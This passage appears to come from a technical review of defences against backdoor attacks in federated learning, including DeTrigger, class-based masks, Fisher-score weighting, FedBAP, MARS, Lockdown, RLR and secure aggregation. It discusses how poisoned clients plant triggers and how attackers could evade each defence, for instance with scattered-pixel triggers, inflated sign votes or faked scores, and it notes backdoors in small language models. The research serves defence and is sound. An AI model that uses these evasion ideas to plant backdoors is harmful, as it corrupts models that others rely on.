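In a first test on MNIST digits, the trigger was four white bars in the corner of the image. With only ten clean images, the bars were visible in the averaged gradients of all five backdoored models. On harder data, the server also divides the model's scores by 5 before turning them into probabilities, which makes the predictions less confident. Lee and colleagues found that this brought the candidate closer to the real trigger.

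Honest models produce candidates too, so the server has to tell real triggers from accidental patterns. It first measures each candidate's total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(x) = Σ ( |xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ| + |xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ| )

A solid patch has low total variation because its pixels differ from their neighbours only at the edges. For example, a 4 × 4 block of ones on a background of zeros scores 16, while sixteen ones scattered so that none are adjacent score 64. The server treats a model as suspicious if any of its candidates scores below a threshold.

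With uneven data, some honest models fall below the threshold and some backdoored ones stay above it. The server therefore pastes each suspicious candidate trigger into clean images and clears the model if its predictions don't change. It then tries the confirmed triggers on all the remaining models. Attackers who share a trigger would need to hide it in all their models, because finding it in one exposes the others.

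### Removing the weights the trigger uses

The server could reject the models it has identified. Lee and colleagues tested the effect of this with ten clients training on MNIST. The five attackers held images of the digits 7, 8 and 9, which the five honest clients lacked. When a server with perfect knowledge excluded the attackers, the ASR was 2.0%, compared with 50.3% under FedAvg. However, the figure for the three digits, apparently accuracy, was 37.5%, compared with 90.1% under FedAvg.

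The set-up favours keeping the attackers' models, since only the attackers have examples of three of the digits and they train on them properly, which a real attacker need not do. Still, it shows why a defender might prefer to mask some of a malicious client's weights and use the rest.

DeTrigger does this by running images with the reconstructed trigger through each malicious model. It ranks the model's weights by the size of their gradients on these images, sets the highest-ranked weights to zero and then averages all the models as usual. The description of this step doesn't specify how many weights to set to zero.

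Zeroing a weight in one client's model pulls the average toward zero, while ignoring that client's change does not. Suppose nine honest clients send 0.30 for a weight and an attacker sends 0.50. FedAvg gives 0.32. If the server zeroes the attacker's value and still divides by ten, the result is 0.27, while leaving the attacker out for that weight would give 0.30. With four attackers out of ten clients, zeroing would reduce the weight to 0.18. This does little harm if the weight affects only the backdoor, but it damages the main task if the weight also matters for honest data.

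### DeTrigger's results

Lee and colleagues used 100 clients, 25 of them malicious, and sampled ten per round. The data was uneven, with a β of 0.5, and the attackers put a small red square on a quarter of their images. The tests used a small two-layer network for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and traffic signs, and a ResNet-18 for the larger photographs of STL-10.

The paper shows overall ASR and accuracy only in plots. Its headline figure, a 98.9% reduction in the attack, is from CIFAR-100, which had the largest drop of the four datasets. The paper describes the effect on main-task accuracy as small. On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, DeTrigger was more accurate than a baseline that excluded the attackers using prior knowledge of who they were, which fits the MNIST experiment.

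A rough reconstruction of the trigger was often enough. On STL-10, the recovered pattern was hard to recognise, but deleting the weights it activated still weakened the backdoor. Backdoors often respond to imperfect copies of their trigger, which helps the defender.

The server needs between 10 and 1,000 clean images. The defence blocked about 60% of the attack with one image and did noticeably better with ten. As with FLAIN, the clean images in these experiments came from the same dataset as the clients' images, so a server that had to collect its own might do worse.

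DeTrigger's largest improvement over older ways of reconstructing triggers is in running time. Neural Cleanse and TABOR, two methods for centrally trained models, search for a trigger by optimisation. For a round with 50 clients, half of them malicious, DeTrigger took about 0.71 seconds. TABOR took 183 times as long, or about 130 seconds, and Neural Cleanse took 251 times as long, or about three minutes, which is the source of the "251 times faster" in the abstract. The trimmed mean was about three times faster than DeTrigger.

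Lee and colleagues discuss an adaptive attacker but do not test one. They suggest that an attacker could choose a trigger with high total variation, such as the sixteen isolated pixels above, and that the server could respond by raising its threshold. That would flag more honest models, which the second check would have to clear. Three of the eight trigger shapes they tried consisted of separate pixels. These shapes were harder to reconstruct, but DeTrigger still suppressed the attack. However, the attackers in that test hadn't designed the patterns to evade the defence.

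### Keeping what each class needs

A server can also build a mask by looking for the weights that ordinary classes use, rather than for a trigger. *Privacy Preserving and Robust Aggregation for Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Non-IID Settings* (Arazzi, Cihangiroglu and Nocera, 2025) presents such a mask for cross-silo learning, in which a few institutions, such as hospitals or banks, train a model together. Their data often differs greatly, so their models tend to be best at different classes.

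In FedAvg, every client reports how many training examples it has, which could reveal the size of a hospital. The new method avoids this because clients send only gradient updates. To compute the masks, the server also needs a labelled validation set covering every class, although Arazzi and colleagues describe the method as relying solely on gradient updates.

In each round, the server tests client i's model on every class and picks the one on which it is most accurate. It then computes the gradient of the loss on that class's validation images. The half of the weights with the largest gradients get a mask value of 1, and the other half get 0.5. To avoid sudden changes, the server mixes 60% of this new mask with 40% of the client's previous one. With Mᵢ for the resulting mask and wᵢ for the client's model, the shared model becomes

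new w = Σᵢ ωᵢ · (Mᵢ ⊙ wᵢ) / Σᵢ ωᵢ

where the client weight ωᵢ is the sum of all the entries in Mᵢ. Arazzi and colleagues intend this to give more influence to clients with more relevant weights.

But the formula as printed gives every client the same influence. Each new mask has half its entries at 1 and half at 0.5, so they always add up to 0.75 times the number of model weights. Mixing it with an earlier mask that has the same total leaves that total unchanged. Any benefit must therefore come from the masks and not from the client weights.

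The formula also shrinks the model, because it multiplies the weights themselves by the mask. Suppose all ten clients send 0.40 for some weight, five with a mask value of 1 and five with 0.5. The new value is 0.30. If all ten mask values are 0.5, it is 0.20. Dividing by the sum of the mask values at that weight would have kept it at 0.40. Local training can reverse some of this shrinkage, but it may be one reason the method learns slowly in its early rounds.

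Without attackers, the finished models were usually more accurate than FedAvg's. The table gives main-task accuracy in percent with ten clients and a ResNet-18.

| Dataset | β | FedAvg | Class masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.125 | 52.4 | 60.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 61.4 | 65.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.125 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.125 | 79.5 | 78.2 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 |

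The paper's claimed gains of 5–20% are relative. The rise from 52.4% to 60.2%, for example, is 7.8 percentage points, or a relative gain of 14.9%. Computing the masks also slows the server, which took 6.45 seconds to combine the models in each round, compared with 0.15 seconds for FedAvg.

### One attacker and three

A mask that favours weights used by ordinary classes should weaken a backdoor, because the weights behind a backdoor matter little on clean images. Those weights keep at least half their value, so the mask doesn't remove the backdoor. Arazzi and colleagues tested the mask with pixel triggers divided among the attackers, who poisoned 20% of their data. The table gives accuracy followed by attack success rate (ASR), with one or three attackers among the ten clients.

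| Dataset and β | FedAvg, one | Class masks, one | FedAvg, three | Class masks, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.125 | 47.6 / 36.7 | 35.2 / 12.6 | 49.3 / 84.8 | 11.7 / 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.3 | 53.8 / 36.9 | 53.5 / 7.8 | 55.1 / 77.3 | 17.0 / 98.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 56.5 / 37.0 | 59.6 / 11.3 | 57.2 / 87.0 | 32.3 / 89.8 |
| FashionMNIST, 0.125 | 76.4 / 37.2 | 44.6 / 4.5 | 72.8 / 91.7 | 10.3 / 100.0 |
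| FashionMNIST, 0.3 | 87.0 / 71.8 | 80.8 / 10.5 | 85.4 / 99.5 | 20.7 / 100.0 |
| FashionMNIST, 0.5 | 87.4 / 57.7 | 81.1 / 11.7 | 86.6 / 98.0 | 44.8 / 99.9 |

Against one attacker, the masks brought the ASR below 13% in every setting. On CIFAR-10, they reduced accuracy little or not at all unless the data was very uneven. On FashionMNIST, they reduced it by at least 6 points, and by almost 32 points at β = 0.125.

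Against three attackers, the model collapsed. An accuracy of 10% on a task with ten classes is no better than guessing. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell to about 1% and the ASR rose above 99.9%, as expected from a model that gives almost every image the attackers' label. An ASR of 100% is therefore more a sign of a broken model here than of a working backdoor.

Arazzi and colleagues argue that the collapse makes the attack easy to detect and therefore ineffective. That is true for an attacker who needs to stay hidden, but three clients out of ten could use the same attack to ruin the model on purpose. FedAvg lost at most 8 points of accuracy under this attack.

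They argue that gradients from honest data shrink once the model has nearly finished learning, so the backdoor's gradients stand out and enter the half that the mask keeps, and mixing in old masks keeps them there. They suggest stopping training early or removing clients whose updates coincide with a fall in accuracy, but do not test either. Random mislabelling by almost half the clients did much less damage, and accuracy stayed above FedAvg's on both CIFAR datasets. The damage was presumably smaller because random errors partly cancel out.

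The paper compares its mask only with ordinary averaging methods, not with other backdoor defences. It says that the mask defends against backdoors by design, but also that it isn't explicitly a defence. Neither this paper nor *DeTrigger* proves a robustness guarantee.

### Scores that clients compute themselves

Clients can also report which weights matter to them, so the server doesn't need clean data. *Parameter Disparities Dissection for Backdoor Defense in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2024, a different group from Lockdown's) has each client compute an approximate Fisher information score for every weight. This score is the average squared gradient of the log-probability the model gives the correct label, so it is large where a small change in the weight would strongly affect the model's predictions. The client rescales its scores to between 0 and 1 and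 sends them with its update. The server multiplies each update by its scores, measures how far the result is from the average, groups the clients by this distance and drops the more distant group. It then enlarges the remaining clients' changes by up to 46%, depending on each weight's score, and doesn't set any of them to zero. On CIFAR-10 with 30% of clients malicious and β = 0.5, the backdoor failed 90.5% of the time, compared with 41.2% under FedAvg, and accuracy was slightly higher. When the server dropped distant clients without using the scores, the backdoor failed only 29.0% of the time, which is worse than FedAvg. The method can't remove a backdoor that is already in the model. It also depends on honest reporting, and an attacker could send the scores of a model it had trained on clean data.

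### A mask on pixels and a score for neurons

Two other defences from 2025 use similar language but don't mask weights. *FedBAP* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds a mask with the height and width of an image to mark where a trigger might be. Each client searches for the smallest region that can switch predictions to some target label. The server averages the clients' masks and keeps the pixels that average at least 0.5. Clients then put a disruptive pattern in that region of their own images and train the model to give the correct labels anyway. This is meant to stop the model from relying on the trigger, and any weight can change during training.

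*MARS* (Wan, Ning and colleagues, 2025) examines individual neurons. It defines a neuron's backdoor energy as the average difference in its output between clean inputs and the same inputs with the trigger. The server has neither the clean inputs nor the trigger, so it uses an upper limit on the energy. This limit is the neuron's own Lipschitz constant (the most its output can change per unit of change in its input) multiplied by the constants of all the earlier layers and the average size of the trigger. Within a layer, only the neuron's own constant differs between neurons, and the server can compute it from the weights.

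MARS takes the top 5% of these values in each layer, compares their distribution across clients and rejects the whole model of any client it classifies as malicious. This also discards whatever the client learned from honest data, as in the MNIST experiment with missing digits. The proof covers only the upper limit on energy, not how often the server identifies attackers correctly. A neuron that responds strongly to a common texture can have as high a limit as one that responds to a trigger.

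MARS uses a score similar to that of CLP, the pruning method that did badly on finished federated models. MARS computes its score on each client's model before averaging, when the attackers' unusual values should be easier to see.

### When a trigger can't be reconstructed

Wan and colleagues chose the upper limit because they doubted that a server could reconstruct triggers reliably. The server's data may differ from the clients', and the server may reconstruct a complex trigger incorrectly. Searching for one trigger per class is also slow when there are many classes. DeTrigger largely solves the speed problem, though it still needs 50,000 candidates for 50 clients and 1,000 classes. It does less to solve the other two problems.

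Semantic triggers are harder to find. DeTrigger averages gradients pixel by pixel, which works if the trigger is always in the same place, but a racing stripe can appear anywhere in a photograph of a car, at any angle and size. If the stripe covers a particular pixel in one image out of twenty, averaging reduces its signal at that pixel to a twentieth, and the rest of the image can easily outweigh it. The server's clean images may not contain a striped car. A search for compact patches also won't find a trigger such as an unusual colour of aeroplane.

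Wang and colleagues include trigger reconstruction among the defences that can fail when honest clients' loss is flat. A standard inequality shows how an inaccurate reconstruction weakens the protection. Write D′ for the real backdoor inputs and D̂ for the reconstructed ones, both with their correct labels, and L(·) for the defended model's average loss on them. If the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance between inputs, then

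L(D′) ≤ L(D̂) + K · W₁(D′, D̂)

W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance the reconstructed inputs would have to move to match the real ones, with their labels unchanged. The defence can make L(D̂) small by training or by deleting weights, but the loss on the real trigger may still exceed L(D̂) by as much as the second term.

A 4 × 4 patch in a colour image has 48 values between 0 and 1. If the reconstruction is wrong by 0.1 in each, the distance is 0.1 · √48, or about 0.69. With K = 1 and a loss of 0.05 on the reconstructed trigger, the loss on the real one is at most 0.74, which means the correct label gets a probability of at least about 48%. If the real inputs are instead aeroplanes of an unusual colour, and the reconstruction misses the colour entirely, the distance can be much larger. For an aeroplane that covers 300 pixels, with each of their 900 values wrong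 by 0.3, it is 9. The bound then guarantees practically nothing, because it allows a loss of 9.05, or a probability as low as about 1 in 8,500.

The inequality gives only an upper bound on how much protection is lost to an error in the reconstructed trigger. A defence can do better than the bound, as FLIP did against the edge-case attack on CIFAR-10 when it also reconstructed triggers. A faint trigger changes the input very little, so a model that responds to it must have a large K, and even a small reconstruction error could then remove much of the protection.

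Later tests also show that reconstruction can fail against triggers with a definite pattern. Yan and colleagues compared FLIP with their own method on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and 100 clients, 10 of them malicious. The table shows the average ASR over the last 20 rounds.

| Attack | FedAvg | FLIP | FedBAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, a fixed pattern | 97.9 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| LP | 91.3 | 8.6 | 2.3 |
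| A3FL, an optimised pattern | 100.0 | 100.0 | 2.4 |

FLIP also failed completely against A3FL on CIFAR-100 and with a second network. FedBAP's success shows that an optimised trigger doesn't always defeat a defence that looks for triggers, although FedBAP's designers ran these tests themselves.

FedBAP may succeed because it requires so little information about the trigger. When Yan and colleagues replaced its calculated pattern with a random one in the same region, the ASR against BadNets rose only from 1.6% to 2.3%. Without the mechanism that keeps the training pressure strong, the ASR was 97.3%. The clients therefore had to train hard enough, but only against some pattern in roughly the right place. The right strength is difficult to choose without knowing the ASR. With 40% of clients malicious, the A3FL backdoor returned when the step size that controls the pressure was below 3, and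 accuracy fell when it was 4.

A semantic trigger, such as a striped car, has no fixed location for a defense to find. *DeTrigger* tests only patches, and the class masks and the Fisher scores were also tested only on pixel patterns, so these results don't show how well any of the three would work against semantic triggers.

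## Tests by outsiders, and masks under secure aggregation

Most published results on masks come from their designers, who also chose the attacks, networks and settings. Tests by outsiders are scarcer and mostly less favourable. Nearly all tests of both kinds assume that the server can read every client's update, which many real systems prevent by using secure aggregation.

### RLR and trimming in BackFed

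BackFed, the suite by Dao and colleagues, includes 17 defences and 14 attacks. None of the defences is strictly a mask. The closest is RLR, which counts signs as the sign-agreement mask does, but reverses the average where clients disagree. BackFed also includes the trimmed mean and supports FL-WBC, but the paper gives no results for FL-WBC.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 for 2,000 rounds without attackers, to an accuracy of 74.0%. Each defence then ran for 300 rounds without an attack, so that training could adjust to the defence. The attack lasted another 300 rounds. Ten of the 100 clients were malicious and the server sampled ten per round, so each round had one attacker on average. For FEMNIST, the handwriting dataset, the server sampled 30 of 3,550 clients. The table gives the average ASR over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

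| Attack | FedAvg, CIFAR-10 | RLR, CIFAR-10 | FedAvg, FEMNIST | RLR, FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 58.2 | 11.3 | 65.2 | 0.2 |
| Distributed pattern | 37.8 | 23.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Edge-case | 46.6 | 2.8 | 91.6 | 0.0 |
| A3FL | 96.9 | 64.5 | 60.1 | 0.2 |
| IBA | 100.0 | 60.8 | 97.6 | 73.9 |

RLR does well on average here, but its ASR varies widely. On CIFAR-10, all five attacks reached an ASR of 100% under RLR at some point, including the edge-case attack, which never got above 50.5% under FedAvg. Dao and colleagues define a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attack stops in which the ASR stays above 50%. The edge-case backdoor had a lifespan of 133 rounds under RLR and zero under FedAvg.

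The likely reason is that RLR had damaged the model. When the researchers trained models from scratch without attackers, RLR reached 27.9% accuracy, compared with 74.8% for FedAvg and 70.8% for the trimmed mean. (The appendix lists these figures under FEMNIST, but FedAvg's is close to the CIFAR-10 model's 74.0%.) A model that poor may give most images the same label for many rounds at a time. Its ASR would be near 100% when that label is the attacker's and near zero when it isn't. Dao and colleagues suggest instead that reversal breaks the link between the trigger's features and the attacker's label. Their tables don't give RLR's accuracy under attack, which would help decide between the two explanations.

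The trimmed mean did well only when the attackers scaled up their updates and all attacked in a single round. In that case, its ASR on CIFAR-10 was 0.8%, compared with 99.4% for FedAvg. When the attackers sent updates of ordinary size over 300 rounds, it did worse than FedAvg when the trigger was a fixed pattern.

Dao and colleagues also found mistakes in the attack code that other researchers use for testing. Most implementations add the trigger after rescaling the image's pixel values, although a real attacker can only alter the original image. A3FL's official code allows pixel values that no real image could have, and the attack became much weaker when Dao and colleagues fixed this. Some published tests against A3FL may therefore have used an attack that nobody could carry out.

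On text, BackFed tests attacks but no defences. The ASR of model replacement stayed above 95% for 200 rounds after the attackers stopped, both in a next-word model trained on Reddit comments and in ALBERT, a small language model used to classify the sentiment of tweets.

Dao and colleagues found that distributed triggers, which are split among attackers, are weaker than a fixed pattern when the server samples attackers at random, because the attackers seldom take part together. In 875 training runs, Lian and colleagues found that much of the attack's reputation comes from using more attackers. Adding attackers raised the ASR by between 7.5 and 83.4 points on average, while splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed it by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. After a repair with Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs triggers, a backdoor with its trigger pieces in the corners of the image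 kept an ASR 23.0 points higher than one with the whole trigger. Masks that look for compact patterns, such as DeTrigger's, may have a similar weakness, although the study tested a different method.

### Lockdown on smaller networks

In *Efficient Backdoor Defense for Federated Learning with Partial Model Inspection*, Wilkerson, Lama and colleagues tested Lockdown and RLR against their own defence, BOD. BOD checks only the last layer's biases (ten numbers per client on CIFAR-10) and rejects clients whose values are unusual. A hybrid version then applies RLR to the remaining clients.

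The main test had ten clients with evenly distributed data. One malicious client added a plus sign to half its images of a single class and relabelled them, for example from dog to horse. The table gives main-task accuracy followed by ASR, both in percent.

| Dataset and network | FedAvg | RLR | Lockdown | BOD hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet-style | 79.5 / 91.0 | 54.1 / 3.6 | 53.7 / 69.5 | 74.2 / 7.3 |
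| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 85.1 / 43.2 | 57.5 / 8.0 | 85.1 / 6.3 | 78.2 / 8.3 |
| FashionMNIST, LeNet-style | 93.4 / 100.0 | 92.5 / 0.0 | 89.9 / 69.0 | 91.9 / 1.8 |

Lockdown worked on the ResNet-9, which has about 6.6 million weights, without reducing accuracy. It failed on the AlexNet-style network, which has about 537,000 weights, and on the LeNet-style one, which has about 1.2 million. Wilkerson and colleagues say the final vote becomes less reliable in smaller models, but do not explain why.

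One possible reason is the swap rate. At Lockdown's default, a client swaps 0.01% of each layer's weights in the first round and fewer later, so a layer with under 10,000 weights would swap less than one weight. The LeNet-style network has 1,199,648 weights in total, which matches a common design whose layers have 288, 18,432, 1,179,648 and 1,280 weights. If the program rounds down, the first and last layers never swap anything, so all clients keep the same masks there and the vote can't remove a backdoor from those layers. The second layer swaps one weight per round for about half of training. The ResNet-9 also has a small first and last layer, but every layer between them is large enough for at least seven swaps in the first round.

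Model size can't be the whole explanation, because Lockdown also tested a LeNet on FashionMNIST and reported an ASR of only 4.4% on even data. That test used 40 clients and a trigger that worked on every class. Rerunning the new test with a higher swap rate would show whether frozen layers are the cause.

With 40 clients and a distributed trigger, Lockdown had an accuracy of 13.6% and an ASR of 84.2% on the AlexNet-style network. Accuracy this close to guessing suggests that training or the final deletion had broken the model, so the ASR is weak evidence about the backdoor. Lockdown was also the slowest of the six methods per round.

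RLR's low accuracy on CIFAR-10 may come from the small number of clients. Suppose each client has a 70% chance of pushing a weight in the right direction. With ten clients and the researchers' threshold of 4, the right direction wins by at least the threshold 65% of the time. With 40 clients and a threshold of 8, it does so 94% of the time. This fits the distributed test, where RLR had 40 clients and reached 71.8% accuracy on the AlexNet-style network instead of 54.1%.

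### Why combine defences

Fenaux and colleagues expect any single kind of defence to leave a gap. For example, suppose a filter stops every attack more than 5 units from the honest average, and a later repair removes every backdoor less than 3 units away. An attack 4 units away would survive both. A repair that worked up to 6 units would leave no gap.

Their repair is to train further on the server's clean data, limiting the size of each gradient. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, against their fully informed attackers. The table shows how many attackers were needed to break each defence, and the accuracy and ASR of the combination. They appear to count a defence as broken when the ASR passes 50%.

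| First defence | Attackers needed, alone | Attackers needed, with repair | Accuracy / ASR with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on update length | 1 | 4 | 83.5 / 67.9 |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 79.1 / 84.7 |
| Krum | 1 | more than 8 | 76.0 / 26.9 |
| FLAME | 2 | more than 8 | 74.9 / 13.7 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | more than 8 | 79.6 / 35.5 |

The repair and Krum each failed alone against one attacker (the repair's ASR was 87.5%), but eight attackers could not break the two together. This is good evidence for combining different kinds of defence, although attackers can still succeed on up to about a third of triggered images against an "unbroken" combination. The three unbroken combinations were also 5 to 10 points less accurate than an undefended model with eight attackers, which had an accuracy of 84.6%. On uneven data, their ASRs were between 12.6% and 37.9%.

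Fenaux and colleagues count 13 broken defences in their introduction, but their experiments cover only seven. For the other six, including MARS and a detector based on sign alignment, they designed attacks but did not run them. They did not test any coordinate-wise mask.

Median of means, which comes closest, averages the clients' updates in random groups and takes the median of the group averages for each weight. Two attackers broke it, and the repair didn't help. Each weight moved only slightly in the attackers' direction, but the changes added up over millions of weights. A sign-agreement mask could have the same weakness, though it would at least block the weights on which honest clients visibly disagree with the attackers.

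Wilkerson and colleagues also found a large benefit from combining defences. On handwritten digits with uneven data and 30% of clients malicious, RLR alone had an ASR of 99.9% and BOD alone had 98.7%, but the hybrid had 1.5%. RLR's threshold was 7 votes with 33 clients per round. About ten of those clients were attackers, so they could reach the threshold by themselves whenever the honest clients split evenly. BOD presumably removed enough attackers to prevent this. But both defences restrain updates without repairing the model, so the theory predicts that an adaptive attacker could get past the hybrid, which the paper doesn't test.

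### When the server sees only a sum

Under secure aggregation, pairs of clients share random numbers that cancel in the total. Suppose three clients want to add up 0.5, −0.2 and 0.3. The first and second share the number 7, the first and third −4, and the second and third 2:

- client 1 sends 0.5 + 7 − 4 = 3.5
- client 2 sends −0.2 − 7 + 2 = −5.2
- client 3 sends 0.3 + 4 − 2 = 2.3

The server adds these and gets 0.6, the correct total, but can't work out any client's value. Real systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so each message looks completely random.

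The SparseFed paper deals with this problem more directly than the other mask papers discussed here. The other entries in the table are inferences from each defence's formulas, not published results.

| Defence | What the server needs | Possible with sums alone? |
|---|---|---|
| SparseFed | Sum of updates | Yes, with proof of each update's length |
| Sign-agreement mask without trimming, RLR | Sum of updates and sum of signs | Yes, with proof that the signs are valid |
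| Trimmed mean, invariant aggregator | Every client's value for each weight | No |
| Lockdown | Sum of masked updates, then sum of masks | Yes, but with fewer checks and savings |
| FL-WBC | Sum of updates | Yes |
| FLAIN | Finished model and clean images | Yes |
| DeTrigger, class masks | Every client's model | No |

SparseFed selects the k largest entries after averaging, so the server needs only the sum of the updates to choose them. Clipping is harder because the server can't measure individual updates it can't see. Panda and colleagues informally sketch a solution, which they did not build, in which each client proves cryptographically that its update's squared entries add up to at most L², without revealing them. They estimate that this would take under 30 seconds on a recent phone with a purpose-built proof system. The final check on 100 clients' lengths would take 1 MB and about 2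 milliseconds. They also note that some deployed systems don't use secure aggregation because of its overhead, so their servers can clip updates directly. SparseFed may be the easiest mask to combine with secure aggregation, but it also made the edge-case attack stronger in the 2024 re-test.

To measure **sign agreement**, the server needs a second secure sum, in which each client enters −1, 0 or 1 for every weight. With 20 clients, each total lies between −20 and 20 and fits in 6 bits. For a ResNet-18, this adds about 8.8 MB to a 46.8 MB update. The sum leaks a little information, since a total of 20 means every client's sign was positive.

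Cheating is a bigger problem. If 19 honest clients vote against a change and an attacker enters 30 instead of 1, the total is +11, an agreement of 0.55, which passes a threshold of 0.2. Clients would have to prove that each of 11.7 million entries is a valid sign and matches their update, which is much more work than proving a single length. Panda and colleagues also note that sign aggregation needs secure computation beyond clipping.

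A trimmed mean can't be computed from sums alone, because it requires the individual values. Suppose five clients each send 0.10 in one case, while in another four send 0.01 and one sends 0.46. Both sets add up to 0.50 and have five positive signs, but after dropping the highest and lowest values, the average is 0.10 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. The invariant aggregator therefore can't run on sums, and without trimming, its mask did little against the edge-case attack.

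The server could securely add up small groups of clients and discard the most extreme group averages, but one attacker can corrupt a whole group's average. If 4 of 20 clients are malicious and the server forms five random groups of four, at least three groups contain an attacker about 86% of the time. Even a median of the group averages would then lack an honest majority. More elaborate cryptography could sort the hidden values, but would have to do so for every weight.

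Lockdown's final vote needs only the number of masks that contain each weight, so one secure sum of the masks is enough. Clients would have to prove that their entries are 0 or 1, because otherwise a single attacker could enter 20 and save any weight from removal. During training, the server also adds up masked updates, but under secure aggregation it could no longer check that a client had changed only the weights in its mask.

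Hiding the masks would remove Lockdown's fourfold saving in communication. The server couldn't tell which weights to send to each client, and clients would have to upload random-looking values for all weights. If clients instead revealed their masks and sent only the weights in them, the sum for any weight in only one client's mask would equal that client's own value, so the server would see it.

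A server could also inspect a small part of each update while the rest stays hidden. BOD uses only the last layer's biases, which Wilkerson and colleagues present as a way to limit privacy leaks. Clients could reveal those biases first, and the server could then run secure aggregation with the clients it accepts. But an attacker would only have to make those few biases look ordinary to be accepted.

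Only one combination that Fenaux and colleagues tested, the length limit with further training, could run on sums without inspecting or grouping clients, and it failed against four attackers out of 20. The three unbroken combinations used Krum, FLAME and Multi-Metrics, which compare individual updates.
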